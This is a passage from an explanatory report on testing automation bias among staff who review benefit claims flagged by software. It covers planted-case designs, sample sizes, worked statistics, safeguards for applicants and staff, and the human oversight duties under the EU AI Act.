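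$$n_{\text{clustered}} = n\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,]$$

where $m$ is the number of planted cases per reviewer and $\rho$ is the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer. With 10 cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the office would need $100 \times 1.9$, or 190 cases per arm. That means 19 reviewers in each arm, or 38 in total, and it has only 20.

Giving each reviewer more cases has a limited benefit. With 20 cases each, the office would still need 15 reviewers per arm. The number of reviewers needed stays above $n\rho$, which is 10 here, however large $m$ becomes. An office with only 10 reviewers per arm therefore could not make up for the shortage by planting more cases.

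The office could instead wait for the software's errors to occur naturally. At a false-flag rate of 2 percent, each arm would need 5,000 claims to produce about 100 false flags. The office could find them by re-reviewing only the flagged claims, about 500 per arm. But hiding the output on 5,000 claims would also hide about 400 correct flags, so reviewers might pay some ineligible claims.

The office already hides the output on 50 ordinary claims a day to disguise the test, so after 20 weeks it would have 5,000 such claims. It could then use them to check whether the result from planted errors also holds for natural ones.

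### A worked result

Suppose the first round produces these results.

| Version of the planted claim | Households wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False flag shown | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| Not checked automatically | 11 of 100 | 11% |
| Difference | 12 more | 12 points |

A simple 95 percent interval for the difference is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{100} + \frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{100}} = 0.12 \pm 0.103$$

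or about 2 to 22 points. The office can be fairly confident that false flags cause some wrongful refusals, but it has only a rough idea of how many.

To allow for differences between reviewers, the office subtracts each person's errors without the flag from their errors with it.

| Extra wrongful refusals with the flag, out of five | Number of reviewers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 7 |
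| −1 | 3 |

The average is 0.6 extra errors in five cases, or 12 points again, and the standard deviation between reviewers is 21.9 points. With 20 reviewers, the interval is

$$12 \pm 2.09 \times \frac{21.9}{\sqrt{20}} = 12 \pm 10.3$$

This interval happens to match the first, but it would be wider if reviewers differed more in how strongly the flag influenced them. A mixed-effects model like the one Belzak and colleagues used is an alternative, especially if some reviewers receive more planted cases than others. The model should include a term for each claim as well as each reviewer, because every claim appears twice.

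The office handles about 250,000 claims a year, of which 5,000 are falsely flagged. A bias of 12 points would mean about 600 extra wrongful refusals a year, with a range of roughly 90 to 1,100.

The office can check these figures with a blinded re-review of ordinary claims. Suppose it takes another 600 flagged claims from the same eight weeks, and both re-reviewers agree that 102 of the flags were false. If the original reviewers had refused 30 of those 102 households, or 29 percent, their error rate was 6 points higher on natural false flags than on planted ones. The margin of error on that gap is about 12 points either way, so it could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the planted claims were too easy.

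The same sample shows how often reviewers overrode correct flags, which the office needs to know to calculate their sensitivity and criterion.

### Problems the software leaves unflagged

An omission error in this queue is paying an ineligible claim because the software didn't flag it. To measure the bias, the office takes ineligible claims that the software misses and plants two copies of each in the queue. One copy looks like any other unflagged claim, and the other is labeled "not checked automatically". The bias is the share of unlabeled copies that reviewers wrongly pay minus the share of labeled copies that they wrongly pay.

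These claims are much harder to find than false flags. If one unflagged claim in 100 is ineligible, the office would have to re-review about 10,000 to find 100 ineligible ones, which would take one person 200 working days. A quicker approach is to collect ineligible claims found in other ways, such as through tip-offs or bank records, and keep those the software fails to flag. They may not be typical of all the ineligible claims the software misses, so the office should report where they came from.

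Deleting the flags from problems the software caught would be even easier, but we would learn little about the problems it misses. Software tends to catch the obvious problems, which reviewers are also more likely to notice unaided.

Omission tests may also need more cases. If reviewers miss 40 percent of these problems without the software and 55 percent when it raises no flag, the bias is again 15 points. But the formula now gives about 170 cases per arm instead of 100, because error rates near 50 percent vary more by chance than rates near zero.

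### Uncertain right answers

One might expect mistakes in the re-review to make automation bias look smaller, but they can also make it look larger. Let $q$ be the share of planted "false" flags that are really correct, $B$ the true bias, and $R$ the amount by which a correct flag raises the refusal rate for ineligible households. The test measures

$$D = (1-q)B + qR$$

Refusing an ineligible household is the right decision, but the office would count it as an error. Suppose correct flags raise refusals by 40 points. If both re-reviewers checked each claim and $q$ is 5 percent, the measured 12 points imply a true bias of about 10.5. If only one re-reviewer checked each claim and $q$ is 31 percent, the true bias is roughly zero, because the entire measured effect would come from correct flags that led reviewers to correct decisions.

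Even if the office does not know $R$, it can calculate a range for the true bias. If correct flags never reduce refusals of ineligible households, $R$ lies between 0 and 100 points. With $q$ at 5 percent, the true bias then lies between 7.4 and 12.6 points, before allowing for chance.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss hiring software whose provider considers the outcome unfair if a minority group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the software selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's rule, but the employer could still judge the process fair. In such a queue, a deployer can measure how much the software's output changes decisions, but it can't count errors until it decides whose standard to apply.

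### Reviewers who recognise the test

If reviewers recognise some planted cases and take special care with them, the measured bias will be too small. If recognition removes the bias on a share $s$ of planted cases, the test measures $(1-s)B$, where $B$ is the true bias. At the 5 percent recognition rate in the Houston forensic laboratory, a true bias of 12.6 points would be measured as 12, a negligible difference. At a 30 percent rate, a measured bias of 12 points would mean a true bias of about 17.

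After the round, the office can show each reviewer their 10 planted claims mixed with 10 ordinary ones and ask which were planted. Someone who only guesses will be right half the time. If reviewers are right 65 percent of the time, a simple estimate of $s$ comes from

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.65, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 0.30$$

This is an upper estimate of the problem, because a reviewer might spot an odd detail only on the second look. It would still be a reason for the office to disguise the next set of claims better.

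### Null results and repeat tests

Suppose the office rewrites its guidelines and runs a second round. Reviewers now wrongly refuse 14 of 100 households with a false flag and 11 of 100 without one. The difference is 3 points, with an interval from −6 to 12. This is still compatible with the 12-point bias the office estimated in the first round, so the result doesn't show that the new guidelines solved the problem.

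A null result is useful only if its confidence interval excludes every bias large enough to matter. To rule out a bias above 5 percentage points when both error rates are 10 percent, the office would need about 280 cases per arm, even if the measured difference were exactly zero. A null result for false flags is not evidence about omission errors or about kinds of false flag missing from the sample.

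The data can't show that the new guidelines worked, either. The measured bias fell by 9 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 5. A change between two rounds is much harder to measure than the bias in one, because chance affects both rounds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the bias from 15 to 7.5 points, the office would need about 710 cases per arm in each round. At its current pace, it would take over a year to plant that many.

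An office of this size can realistically detect only large improvements. It can still pool several rounds to estimate its usual bias more precisely, as long as the software, guidelines and staff stay much the same. The remedy suggested for the exam queue was to give new guidelines to only half of the reviewers, but here that would bring back the problem of too few people.

Testers need a new sample of errors for each new version of the software, since an update may fix old mistakes and introduce new ones. When only the guidelines or the screen change, they can reuse the old pool of claims, provided nobody judges the same claim twice. Nobody has established how often deployers should repeat such tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, leave open whether changes of software or staff should trigger them. A sensible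 rule is to repeat the test after any change that could alter the machine's errors or how people respond to them, and once a year otherwise.

### Protecting applicants and staff

A planted claim must never lead to a real payment or refusal letter. The office should keep a hidden list of planted claims and divert decisions on them before they reach the payment system. Every day, it should check the list against the payments and letters issued. A trial run with a few invented claims would show whether the diversion works. Evans and colleagues blocked their planted mammograms from official reporting, and a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report was then told that the case was a test. The benefit office can wait until the end of the round to tell reviewers, because immediate feedback would teach them what planted claims look like.

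Ordinary claims reviewed with the software's output hidden come from real households, so they need a different safeguard. If the software flagged a claim and the first reviewer decides to pay it, a second reviewer should see the flag before the money goes out. The first reviewer's decision still counts towards the unaided baseline. Only about 200 of the 2,000 claims would have a hidden flag, so the extra work is small.

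Staff should know that the programme exists, but not which cases belong to it. Reviewers who discovered a secret test could reasonably lose trust in their employer, although secrecy would avoid any change in behaviour. All 14 radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had given written consent, and none reported recognising a planted case. If the programme is permanent, any extra care it prompts becomes part of normal work, so the result still describes the queue as it operates.

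The office should not punish anyone on the basis of a few planted cases. In the example, one reviewer made three more errors out of five with the flag than without it. Even if all 20 reviewers were equally prone to the bias, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one would show a gap that large. Evans and colleagues suggest that a routine version of their method could assess individuals as well as groups, but the airport data showed that assessing individuals takes far more cases per person.

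Punishment could also distort the result, because reviewers who lose pay only for accepting false flags have reason to reject correct ones too. After the round, the office could instead go over each reviewer's planted claims with them and look for shared causes of mistakes, such as a confusing rule about overtime pay.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces with amendments up to July 2026, mentions automation bias by name. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets public services. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their limits, override them, and "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on their output.

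The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' obligations but does not mention automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

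This division of duties fits the causes of automation bias poorly. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls the software's design and instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and much of the training. They argue that deployers should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that the deployers control its causes. This is their interpretation of the law, as Article 26 does not explicitly require it. They also argue that a warning in the manual should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

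Neither article requires anyone to measure the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. Langer and colleagues warn that a checklist could confirm that staff had heard of automation bias without showing that they catch the system's errors. As one option, they suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment if the answers are unclear.

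Measurements could also serve as evidence in a legal dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias and re-enacting an oversight process after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely mainly on expert testimony about working conditions and records. An organisation that already had results from planted cases could offer direct evidence instead.

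The same evidence could matter under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court treated a score as an automated decision when the lender's final decision depended decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that following the AI Act's oversight rules does not guarantee that a decision counts as human. Comparing reviewers' decisions with and without the system's output would show how much those decisions depend on it.

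The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education or public services | 2 December 2027 |
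| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The housing benefit office would probably fall under the first date. A more general duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies, but the amended version on EUR-Lex does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

No harmonised standard yet prescribes a test for automation bias. These standards matter because a system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

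A standard on human oversight is in preparation. The contents list of *AI trustworthiness friendly framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias". That clause starts on the same page as the clause on awareness and the next topic, so it is unlikely to give a detailed procedure with sample sizes. According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, and the final text may differ. For now, deployers have to design their own tests, and those with stand-alone systems have about a year before the obligations apply.
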